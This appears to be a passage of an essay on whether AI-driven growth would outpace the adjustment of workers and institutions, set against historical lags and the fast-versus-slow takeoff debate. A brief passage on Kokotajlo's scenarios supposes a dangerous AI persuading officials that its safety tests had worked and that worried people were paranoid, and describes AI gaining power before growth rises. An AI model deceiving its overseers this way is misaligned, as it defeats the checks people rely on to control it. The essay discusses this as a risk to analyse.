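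But this measure counts a firm that uses a chatbot for emails the same as one that automates half its work, so it can miss a large increase in AI use by firms that already used it. The share of working hours in which people use AI would be more informative. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study expect generative AI to assist with 10% of US working hours in 2030, or 24% if AI progresses rapidly, up from an estimated 3% in 2024.

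AI can increase activity more than output, as in software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Weak links are a likely explanation, since someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and fix problems before a release. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and these other steps is 0.5, the figures fit a process in which coding is a little over a third of the work. Even unlimited coding would then raise releases by only 56% unless the other steps became faster too (own calculation). The extra code may also be less valuable than what programmers wrote before, and neither figure measures how useful the released software is.

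### What AI revenue would mean for growth

AI companies' revenue is growing much faster than the economy, and extrapolating it shows how long such growth could continue before it becomes noticeable in GDP. The next table assumes that AI companies initially earn $100 billion a year, or about 0.1% of world output, that all of this is extra output, and that the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. It compares two cases (own calculation). In the first, AI revenue triples every year. In the second, it triples in the first year, but its growth rate then halves each year, from 200% to 100%, 50% and so on.

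| Year | AI's share of world output if revenue keeps tripling | World growth if revenue keeps tripling | World growth if revenue growth fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 17% | 16% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 38% | 37% | 3.0% |

Revenue is only a rough measure of what AI adds to output. AI companies spend much of it on chips and electricity that other firms produce, and customers may pay for AI by cutting other spending. But customers may gain far more than they pay. Revenue could stop tripling long before AI reached a large share of output if companies ran short of chips, prices fell or customers had no more tasks that AI could do well.

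World growth in the two cases differs by only 0.3 percentage points in the second year, no more than a routine forecast revision. The hyperbolic path that takes thirty years to reach 30% growth would give about 3.2% in the second year. GDP figures for the first two years would therefore fit a temporary boom, a gradual acceleration over decades or explosive growth four years later. Revenue would separate the first two cases sooner, because revenue that kept tripling would already be 50% higher by the second year.

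## Evidence on how fast workers and institutions adjust

If GDP figures give little warning of an acceleration, a lot depends on how quickly people can respond once it has begun. The time people took to adjust in past transitions varied widely. Drug companies produced a Covid vaccine in under a year, but British cotton mills had employed children for about sixty years before salaried inspectors enforced any limit on their hours. Some adjustments took less time when change was faster, but workers who lost an occupation in mid-career often never fully recovered.

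### Two arguments about the speed of change

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Karl Polanyi argued that the harm from economic change depends on how fast it happens compared with how fast people can adjust. His main example was enclosure in England under the Tudors and early Stuarts, when landowners fenced off shared fields and often turned cropland into sheep pasture. Enclosure helped the wool industry grow, but many families lost their homes and livelihoods. Polanyi argued that the Crown's laws against enclosure slowed it down, which gave the dispossessed time to find other work, although later historians had called the laws useless because they failed to stop it. He thought that governments may be able to choose the speed of economic change, even though they often can't choose its direction.

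Faster displacement can leave more people without a livelihood at once, even if the total number displaced is the same. Suppose that 100,000 people lose their land and each needs five years to find another livelihood. If the losses are spread evenly over ten years, up to 50,000 people are without a livelihood at once. If they are spread evenly over fifty years, the number never exceeds 10,000. The total number of years people spend without a livelihood is the same in both cases, unless the search takes longer when more people are looking. Slowing the change therefore helps most when displaced people compete for the same few jobs, or when the government can support only a limited number of them at once.

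Polanyi did not measure how fast enclosure or adjustment happened. His account shows how easily landowners evaded the laws against enclosure. Some got their servants onto the juries, and others escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a field of pasture. His general argument is convincing, but he gives little evidence that these laws slowed enclosure much.

Olson (1963), in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, challenged the common view that economic growth makes countries politically stable. He argued that rapid growth weakens the ties of class, family and guild that hold a society together. The American Interest's *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006), an essay on his work, explains that both winners and losers can cause unrest. The newly rich may resent having little status or political power, and people who have lost their position may resent the winners. Growth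 also brings people into cities, where new ideas spread faster and protests are easier to organise.

Olson thought that rapid growth could make most people poorer for a time. More investment leaves less to consume, prices can rise faster than wages, and a few large gains can raise average income despite many small losses. Suppose five families earn 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and growth changes their incomes to 7, 8, 9, 11 and 25. Average income rises by 20%, but the family in the middle is 10% poorer.

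Olson's examples included Russia before 1917 and Cuba before Castro. He accepted that the instability could have other causes, and he expected his argument to fit traditional societies much better than rich ones that were used to change. The American Interest essay points out that West Germany and Japan grew very quickly after 1945 and remained stable, which it attributes to clear rules that the Allies had largely imposed. So rapid growth doesn't always destabilise a country, but it can damage the institutions people rely on while they adjust, a problem that Polanyi's comparison of speeds can miss.

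### Wages and protective laws in industrial Britain

Britain is the best-known case of workers waiting a long time to benefit from growth. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) calculates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Based on his annual growth rates, wages fell behind output after 1800 and had almost caught up by 1900 (own calculation).

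Allen attributes the lag to a shortage of capital. The new technology made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit rose from about 10% to over 20%. Business owners reinvested much of this profit, and wages rose in line with productivity once there was enough capital to use the new technology fully. If he is right, faster investment would have shortened the lag.

However, the lag may have been much smaller than he thought. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, combines Allen's wage figures with newer estimates of output. Between 1770 and 1820, wages rose by about 12% and output per worker by about 16%. The gap widened after 1820 but was small again by 1850. Labour's share of national income was slightly higher in 1860 than in 1800, and profits gained mainly at the expense of landowners' rents. Other economists estimate that wages rose by 35% or 46.5%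 between 1780 and 1840, compared with about 38% for output per worker. The highest wage estimate implies no lag, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer these estimates.

Allen and Crafts disagree about how workers and owners shared the gains, but both find that wages rose very slowly. A 12% increase over fifty years is hardly noticeable within a working life. Crafts mostly blames slow productivity growth and a rapidly growing population. From earlier experience, he calculates that population growth alone would have reduced wages by about 25%. In this sense, British workers adjusted fairly well to population growth, even though they gained little from the new machines.

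Protective laws took longer still. Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a spinning machine well suited to large mills, in 1769. By 1800, cotton mills employed about 20,000 apprentices, many of them orphans and often under ten, according to UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation*. In 1802, Parliament passed the first law to protect them. Innes reports in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that many magistrates appointed visitors to check the mills, but appointments tailed off and owners increasingly failed to register. An Act of 1831 limited the working day to 12 hours for everyone under 18 but included no means of enforcement. Parliament did not provide salaried inspectors until the Act of 1833.

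The whole process took 64 years, including 31 after Parliament first legislated. British output grew about 2.6-fold in that time (own calculation from Broadberry and van Leeuwen's growth rates). Even the 1833 Act was incomplete, because it required younger factory children to attend school but provided no money for their schooling, according to Education in the UK's *Factories Act 1833*.

Sanitation followed a similar pattern. The reformer Edwin Chadwick published his report on disease and living conditions among the poor in 1842. Fear of a cholera epidemic helped persuade Parliament to create a General Board of Health in 1848, but the board could not compel local boards to act, according to the Health Foundation's *Public Health Act 1848*. CIEH's *150 years of public health act* dates compulsory duties for local authorities to 1866, whereas Newcastle University's *Public Health Reforms*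 says measures became compulsory in 1875. The lag after Chadwick's report was thus between 24 and 33 years. Newcastle University also stresses that working-class men in towns gained the vote in 1867. Part of the delay arose because the people who suffered most from bad sanitation could not vote, and faster economic growth would not necessarily have given them the vote sooner.

### Displaced workers and the people who came after them

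Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied what happened when machines suddenly took over telephone operating, one of the most common jobs for American women in 1920. By 1940, mechanical switches served over half of the US telephone network. The change took two decades nationally, but smaller cities typically switched all their subscribers at once. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used such differences in timing to compare similar women in cities that had and had not switched.

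After a city switched to automatic telephone exchanges, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50–80%. This eliminated nearly 2% of all local jobs for young, white, American-born women, who did most of this work. But women who entered the labour market afterwards were as likely to have jobs as earlier entrants, and more became typists, secretaries or food service workers. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not previously employed secretaries. The study found no clear fall in wages, although its data can't rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

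Women who were already operators did worse. Ten years later, they were less likely to be working at all, and those with jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Older operators lost the most. The switch lowered the chance of still being an operator a decade later by 12–14 percentage points for those over 25, compared with 5 points for those aged 16 to 20. Feigenbaum and Gross also cite a 1933 government survey of 78 displaced operators. A year after losing their jobs, 18 worked for the telephone company again, 33 worked in other industries, and about a third did neither. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less.

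Demand from other employers made the adjustment easier. In cities that suffered most at the start of the Great Depression, young women's employment did fall after the switch. Operators were also a small part of the workforce, and office work was growing throughout this period. The quick recovery is therefore weaker evidence about what would happen if machines took over many occupations at once.

American regions that competed with Chinese imports took much longer to adjust. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared 722 local labour markets across the United States by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. It used China's exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of China's rising production from changes in American demand. Every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people in manufacturing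 jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. Import competition from China explained about a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007.

A later study by Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the total loss at 2.0–2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, or less than 0.2% of US jobs a year (own calculation). But the losses were concentrated in a few places and lasted. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) that import competition stopped intensifying around 2010, yet the most exposed regions still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019.

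*Places versus People* (2025), by Autor and colleagues, followed individual workers. By 2019, the number of jobs in the exposed regions had more than recovered, mainly because young adults and immigrants took jobs in services. Few former manufacturing workers moved into those jobs, and the losses also made people less likely to move away. As with the telephone operators, most of the adjustment came through new workers. Regional employment figures can therefore show a recovery even when many of the people who lost their jobs have not recovered.

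### Schooling and social insurance in South Korea and China

South Korea and China grew several times faster than industrial Britain, and some institutions were in place before growth accelerated. Almost all South Korean children were in primary school by about 1960, so factories could hire young workers who could read.

Social insurance came later. South Korea made health insurance compulsory for large firms in 1977 and extended it to the whole population by 1989. It passed a pension law in 1973 but postponed the scheme until 1988, and unemployment insurance followed in 1995. The pension scheme started 26 years after growth accelerated in 1962, whereas Britain first paid state pensions in 1909, 140 years after Arkwright's patent. On this comparison, the faster-growing country had a much shorter lag, partly because it could copy schemes that already worked elsewhere.

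But Britain's scheme paid people who were already old, whereas South Korea's required years of contributions, so people who retired soon after it began received little or nothing. South Korea introduced a basic pension for older people with low incomes only in 2008, which makes the lag 46 years. By then, its output had grown more than thirtyfold since 1962, while British output had grown only about thirteenfold between 1769 and 1909 (own rough calculations). So South Korea took fewer years to respond than Britain, but its economy had grown more by the time it did. The delay often hurt the people who had worked through the boom. Around 2020, about 40% of older South Koreans had incomes below half the national median, the highest rate in the OECD.

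In China, many rural people lost health coverage when growth accelerated. Collective farms had paid for basic health care in most villages in the 1970s. The reforms that broke up the farms helped start the growth, but they also removed this funding, and most of the village schemes collapsed. The government began a replacement in 2003, which covered more than 90% of the rural population within about seven years. People in the countryside had therefore gone without coverage for some twenty years, although the government built the replacement quite quickly once it chose to pay for it.

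Regulation often came only after a disaster. In 2008, contaminated milk made about 300,000 Chinese babies ill. China passed a stronger food safety law a few months later, although officials had been working on it before the scandal.

### The EU's AI Act and the response to Covid

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, during negotiations over the Act, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI models. The Act came into force in August 2024, and most high-risk duties were due to apply two years later. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

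Companies will therefore have to comply roughly six and a half to seven and a half years after the proposal, unless the EU postpones the duties again. Faster technical progress didn't shorten this lag, and it gave negotiators more to settle. The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. But the EU can act faster when it has a deadline. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it took effect eight months later, just before the duties would have applied.

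The Covid pandemic shows how much urgency and money can speed up a response. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine that December. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, had taken about four years. Governments ordered doses in advance, so companies could prepare for mass production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The trials were also shorter because the virus was spreading rapidly, so researchers waited less time for enough volunteers to fall ill to compare the vaccine with a placebo.

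Other steps still took a fixed amount of time. Volunteers had to wait three weeks between doses, and US regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the second one. Scientists had already been working on this type of vaccine for decades, so the eleven months cover only the last stage of its development.

Income support came even faster, but it was crude. In March 2020, the US government enacted a $2 trillion relief package within two weeks of declaring a national emergency. The package added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a supplement based on each person's wages. Most recipients received more in benefits than they had previously earned.

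### Which lags can get shorter

Lags depend on when one starts counting, and each case had several possible starting points. The table uses the dates given above.

| Change and response | Lag | Main reasons for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Covid genome to first authorised vaccine | 11 months | Trials and safety checks |
| AI Act proposal to high-risk duties | 6.6–7.3 years | Negotiations, technical standards |
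| End of rising Chinese import competition to recovery of exposed workers | Over 9 years, incomplete | Careers, few suitable local jobs |
| Chadwick's report to compulsory sanitation | 24–33 years | Local control, who could vote |
| South Korean acceleration to pensions for people already old | 46 years | Government priorities, scheme design |
| Water frame to factory inspectors | 64 years | Weak enforcement, owners' resistance |

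These cases are a poor sample because they are well known. Historians write about long struggles and dramatic successes more often than about routine adjustments, and the table can't include responses that never happened. The cases also give little direct evidence about explosive growth, because none of these economies grew at close to 30% a year.

Money and urgency helped most when someone already knew what to do. Governments could copy a pension scheme, send cheques or pay for factories before a trial had finished. They saved time mainly by doing several steps at once, which is possible only if the steps don't depend on each other. New technology could also speed up drafting, inspections and payments. But a faster response can still fail if nobody enforces it, as happened with the 1802 factory law.

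Schooling, by contrast, takes a largely fixed number of years. Better teaching could shorten it, but training enough teachers would take years, and their pupils would need more years to grow up. Elections normally come every four or five years, although governments can pass laws between them. Treaties vary more in how long they take. Governments agreed to restrict ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, whereas the main treaty on the law of the sea took nine years to negotiate and another twelve to come into force.

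The slow turnover of careers may be the hardest lag to shorten. If people work for forty years and only new workers learn the new occupations, about 2.5% of the workforce is replaced each year, and replacing half takes twenty years (own calculation). Retraining can speed this up, as it did in the American war economy. But employers there urgently wanted workers and often trained them on the job. Displaced operators and manufacturing workers had to find an employer first, and the older they were, the less time they had to recover their losses.

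## Whether gradual but very rapid growth leaves more time than a sudden takeoff

Suppose a new law or training programme takes five years to have any effect, which is less time than the EU's AI Act will take. How much the economy grows in those five years depends on its growth rate and how much that rate changes. The table below compares four cases (own calculation). In the last two, growth was 3% a year beforehand.

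| Growth in each of the five years | Output after five years (start = 1) | Output expected if earlier growth had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 3% throughout, as before | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 20% throughout, as before | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6%, 12%, 24%, 48%, 96% | 4.3 | 1.16 |
| 100% throughout | 32 | 1.16 |

If growth stays at 20%, the law takes effect in an economy two and a half times as large as the one its drafters knew, but because growth isn't accelerating, they could have predicted this and written the law accordingly. In the third case, output doubles within the first four years, so the path meets Christiano's four-year test for a slow takeoff. But the economy ends up 3.7 times as large as past growth would have suggested. A high growth rate makes a response out of date by the time it arrives, and acceleration creates a separate problem by making it hard to know what to prepare for.

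The gradual path is much easier to cope with than the sudden one, but it gives people extra time only once. Output reaches 4.3 times its original level in about two years on the sudden path and about three years later on the gradual one. If growth then stays at 96%, output rises 29-fold over the next five years, almost as much as in the sudden case. If people take five years to respond at 3% growth, they would have to respond within ten months at 20% growth and within eleven weeks at 100% for output to grow no more in the meantime (own calculations).

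Output is only a rough measure of how much people have to adapt. If households buy twice as much furniture, output rises but courts need no new rules. A cheap new weapon might require an urgent response even though it barely affects GDP.

### The case for a gradual rise

A gradual rise in growth gives people warning. If world growth reached 12% in the second year, everyone would know that something had changed, but output would have risen by only 19% and most of the change would still lie ahead.

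*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* describes several other advantages of a gradual takeoff. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Regulators, who often act only after a problem appears, would have more time to draft, approve and apply new rules. Safety researchers could experiment on AI that is powerful but not yet able to cause a catastrophe, then use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Ordinary people would learn to use AI well and to protect themselves from its misuse.

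A slower pace would also make a lead in AI less decisive. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra considers whether the first country to develop AGI could impose its will on all the others. That country probably could if a six-month lead in AI put its weapons technology centuries ahead. If the same lead put it only a few years ahead, other countries would have more chance to catch up.

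AI might help people adjust. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) recommends building AI tools that help people negotiate and make decisions, and removing rules that make such tools needlessly hard for governments to use. If growth accelerated gradually, people could test these tools while mistakes would still do little harm.

All these advantages depend on people using the extra time. Chadwick's report gave Parliament plenty of warning about sanitation, but compulsory measures still took at least 24 years. Experiments on weaker AI systems are useful only if stronger systems fail in similar ways.

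### Whether a slower takeoff ends later

Christiano points out that a slow takeoff, in his sense, brings larger changes sooner than a fast one would, because weaker AI speeds up growth before very powerful AI exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects a sudden takeoff, objected in 2021 that this comparison relies on a fixed arrival date for superintelligence. In his view, a slow takeoff would start shortly before a fast one finished, and would finish later.

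Whether gradual growth gives people more time to adapt depends on whether it starts before a sudden takeoff would have happened or ends after it. Suppose a sudden takeoff would happen in 2040. If gradual growth also had to end in 2040, it might start in 2035, and people would have five turbulent but informative years instead of five calm ones. If it started in 2040 and ended in 2045, they would have the informative years as well as the calm ones.

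Superintelligence might even arrive sooner with gradual growth, because weaker AI helps people build stronger AI. A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* notes that coding tools already speed up AI research. If nobody used such tools until superintelligence was possible, it would take longer to arrive. This is a reason to take seriously the suggestion in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that a smooth takeoff might take less calendar time.

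Continuous progress can also be extremely fast. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, argue that once a company had AI that could fully replace its employees, it could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold. If those AI systems did AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman AI in under a year. A close observer would see every intermediate step, but the steps would be only a few weeks apart, which is too little time for a legislature to do much in response.

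### Yudkowsky's exchange with Christiano

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky said he mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone. He thinks regulation would prevent weaker AI from raising output much. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would barely help, because most of the delay is bureaucratic. In his view, an AI that could get around such obstacles would already be dangerous. He therefore doubts there will be a four-year period in which AI is capable enough to double world output but nobody builds an AI that can end the world.

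Yudkowsky also denies that an AI with most of the necessary technology would have a large part of the effect. Chimpanzee brains are very similar to human brains, but chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.999 others on average, the reaction dies out. At 1.001 it keeps growing, and after 10,000 rounds it would be about 22,000 times its original size (own calculation).

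Christiano argues mainly that people can usually build a worse version of a technology first, and that a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. He considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern. He thinks the chimpanzee comparison is weak because evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try hard to make AI useful. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when both are progressing at about the same speed. From then on, AI's impact might take about a year to double, rather than a few weeks.

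He did, however, think a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people at first refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then started doing so.

The evidence since 2021 fits both views. Christiano expected companies to invest enormous sums in AI before a takeoff and to bid up the prices of what they needed to build computers. Investment has risen enormously, and computer prices rose in 2026 after falling for decades. But world growth is still about 3%, as Yudkowsky would also expect. Christiano's and Yudkowsky's predictions clearly differ only about what happens once AI can do a large share of people's work.

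### Decisive events before growth rises

Kokotajlo also thinks that GDP could fail to provide a warning, even if takeoff is gradual. He is most concerned about a "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That point could come years before growth rises, because the abilities that let AI gain power may differ from those that let it transform the economy.

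AI could shift political power or become dangerous before it greatly speeds up economic growth. A political faction might pay a million dollars a day for a single brilliant AI adviser, but firms will replace ordinary workers only when AI costs less than their wages. Companies also need years to build factories and win customers, whereas Hernán Cortés took only two years to conquer Mexico. A dangerous AI might not need to conquer anything at first, because it could persuade officials that its safety tests had worked and that the people who still worried were paranoid. Governments might also keep their best AI systems secret, in which case those systems would add little to output.

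In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Growth then rises gradually enough to count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, even though people have already lost control by the time growth begins to rise.

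Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, although world growth hadn't clearly accelerated. A commenter replied that parts of Europe were already growing unusually fast. Between 1500 and 1700, the British population grew by 0.39% a year, compared with 0.18% for the world. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his example. National figures may give earlier warning than world totals, but nobody in 1700 had reliable figures for either.

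Growth may even slow at first. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt describe how technologies such as the electric dynamo and the computer can temporarily reduce output, because firms have to reorganise before they benefit. Christiano, however, has argued that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier products did. Companies could then use each generation widely enough to raise growth before a much better one arrived. This seems more plausible for software than for anything that needs new factories.

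Kokotajlo says his arguments are not conclusive, and we can't infer from his scenarios how likely a loss of control is to come before GDP accelerates. The scenarios do show that a government would be unwise to wait for that acceleration before preparing.

### A century of change in a decade

A gradual start is less helpful if many changes then arrive together. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that AI's total capacity for intellectual work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Once AI's capacity rivals people's, research effort should therefore grow far faster than its present rate of under 5% a year.

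One thought experiment illustrates the pace by compressing the events of 1925–2025 into the decade after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

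Rapid technological progress is hard to adapt to because people and many institutions can't speed up by the same factor. If technology advances ten times as fast, people still can't think or learn ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological progress in which everyone is awake for only 100 minutes a day. Many institutions also follow fixed schedules. In 2020, US regulators held a key meeting about the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give 15 days' public notice.

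Such a decade might not count as explosive growth. A century of 2% growth raises income per person about sevenfold. Doing the same in ten years would take growth of about 22% a year, close to the constant 20% in the table above. A law that took as long as the AI Act would arrive after roughly 70 years' worth of technological change (own calculations). This problem comes from the high rate of change, so it would remain even if the rate had risen gradually.

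MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers could do a lot to help people make good decisions faster, but people would still have to understand and approve those decisions. Some problems would also arise before AI was good enough to help. They therefore recommend settling some questions in advance. For example, countries might find it easier to agree on how to share power now, before anyone knows who would have the most. Such preparation would be useful in both a gradual and a sudden takeoff.

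Researchers also disagree about how quickly new ideas would change the physical world. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticises the common claim that the world would become unrecognisable within a few years of AI automating AI research. Cotra describes a slower view in which the AI research feedback loop speeds up only once machines can also make chips and everything else AI needs. People would then see physical signs of the takeoff before AI could do all scientific work. Even on this view, technology that now sounds like science fiction would arrive within years of science being automated.

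### Complacency and racing

A gradual takeoff could make people careless. The longer AI improves without a catastrophe, the easier it is to dismiss critics as alarmists, and the harder it becomes for the economy to do without AI. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The test was an obvious point before which to check for that danger, but a long series of small AI improvements has no such point.

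The value of gradual progress depends heavily on how much people learn along the way, so small steps are not always safer than one big one. If each of 20 improvements had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 18%. If developers learned enough from each step to halve the risk of the next, the total would be about 2% (own calculations).

Racing to develop AI makes it harder to stop and learn, and as AI becomes more profitable, more companies and governments have a reason to compete. Semafor reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. These aims conflict whenever safety work takes time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticised Amodei for essentially committing to a race because others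 would go ahead regardless.

A gradual takeoff gives more competitors time to join, so more of them have to agree before anyone can safely slow down. A sudden takeoff might involve only one or two developers, but everyone else would have almost no time to negotiate with them.

### Institutions as a brake on growth

Growth might never outpace institutions if it depends on them. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that technology and institutions are the ultimate limits on income per person. It notes that when people move from poor countries to the United States, their wages immediately close more than 40% of the gap with American workers. Their skills are the same as before, so the increase must come mostly from their new surroundings.

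The essay also cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who found that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. New technologies such as electricity occasionally raise that amount. If AI raised it tenfold, from 2% to 20% of today's productivity, productivity growth would jump to 20% but fall below 7% after ten years, because the same amount would be added to a larger total (own calculation). The essay predicts that AI will spread in several waves that raise growth temporarily, perhaps dramatically, but describes sustained growth of 30% as hard to imagine.

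If this is right, slow institutions would protect people from the most extreme growth rates, but they can hold back only activities that need their approval or support. Armed forces can adopt AI without waiting for the agencies that regulate hospitals or building sites, and a new weapon can be dangerous without raising GDP.

Some countries might also choose to have very few rules. If these countries started with 2% of world output and grew by 60% a year while the others grew by 3%, they would produce half of world output within nine years (own calculation). Other countries could slow them down by refusing to sell them chips or buy their products, but British machinery got out despite the export ban.

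Holding growth back can also make it more abrupt later. If AI let potential output double every year for three years, but regulation kept actual growth at 3% a year, potential output would be more than seven times actual output by the end (own calculation). If governments then lifted the rules, output could surge suddenly. This resembles the situation in which Christiano would expect a sudden takeoff, so temporary limits on growth work best if governments lift them gradually.

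### Trading time now for time during the takeoff

Some people want AI to arrive soon because they think this would make the takeoff slower. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that many people at the company think the safest combination is a short wait followed by a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the argument for this position. Its two writers have no connection with OpenAI and don't fully accept the argument.

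They agree that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, but they argue that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. This is partly because of a "compute overhang", computing power that exists but that developers haven't yet used to train more powerful AI. If governments banned large training runs for several years, chips would keep improving and accumulating, and AI could advance very suddenly when the ban ended. They also assumed that a few fairly cautious Western companies led the field and could coordinate more easily than a larger group could later. That is less true now that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also build advanced AI.

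One critic replied that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Another respondent answered that companies can still choose whether to speed up AI development, and used invented odds to show when this might be worthwhile. If making AI safe is very hard, moving faster lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. If it is only fairly hard, moving faster raises the chance from 5% to 50%. With these odds, moving faster improves the overall chance of survival if the probability that safety is only fairly hard is above about 2% (own calculation). This result depends almost entirely on the assumed gain of 45 percentage points, for which the respondent gave no evidence.

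Another commenter guessed that a six-month pause now would shorten the later takeoff by about three months, because hardware would keep improving during the pause. The pause would then be worthwhile if a month during the takeoff was worth less than two months now. A different commenter thought that time during the takeoff was ten times as valuable for safety research as time now, in which case the pause would do more harm than good. Both ratios are guesses, and the relative value of time during the takeoff probably differs between safety research, lawmaking and retraining.

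### The 2026 calls for an extra year or two

In 2026, the heads of some leading AI companies began asking for more time themselves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In four years, he writes, AI went from barely being able to write a working line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He expects the economy to change more slowly than the technology. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted in January that AI would match people within two years but would displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five.

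In September, Amodei asked for an extra year or two in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking international cooperation. The first is the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for other companies. Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would accept outside evaluators too, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators might find reasons to slow down, but gaining an extra year or two would require competitors to cooperate.

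Cotra also thinks that a year or two would be valuable if it let people absorb the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with that of 2200. Its value would depend on when it came. The next table shows how much output grows before a five-year response takes effect, using the gradual path from the start of this section and keeping growth at 96% after the fifth year (own calculation).

| Slowdown | Response that starts now | Response that starts after the first year of 24% growth |
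|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3-fold | 22-fold |
| Two extra years at 3%, before growth rises | 1.6-fold | 22-fold |
| Two extra years at 24%, during the rise | 2.3-fold | 8.7-fold |

An early slowdown helps most with preparations people already know how to make, such as training inspectors or making unemployment benefits easier to expand. It doesn't help with responses, including many safety tests, that can't start until people have seen what more powerful AI does. Two extra years during the rise would be much more useful for those. This is a good argument for starting familiar preparations now and keeping the ability to slow down later.

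Two years would be long enough to develop another Covid vaccine, but far too short for most of the workforce to turn over. The table also assumes that growth resumes where it left off. If companies accumulated unused chips during the slowdown, growth might rise faster afterwards, and some of the benefit would disappear.

### Which disagreements are empirical

Researchers can already study some of these disagreements. AI companies know how many chips they have and how they use them, so they could show how large a compute overhang a pause would create. Developers can also check whether safety methods that worked on one generation of AI still work on the next. People might learn the answers to other factual questions only once a takeoff had begun, including whether AI raises output before it can seize power, and whether governments can restrain military uses and countries with few rules.

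The argument over whether slow takeoff means earlier change is partly about definitions, since the answer depends on which date one holds fixed. People also disagree about values, such as how much future generations count, and better growth forecasts can't settle that. Suppose delaying AI by a year meant losing medical advances that would have saved 10 million lives. If we count only people alive today, the delay would have to reduce the risk of human extinction by about 0.12 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost (own calculation). Someone who also counted future generations would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.
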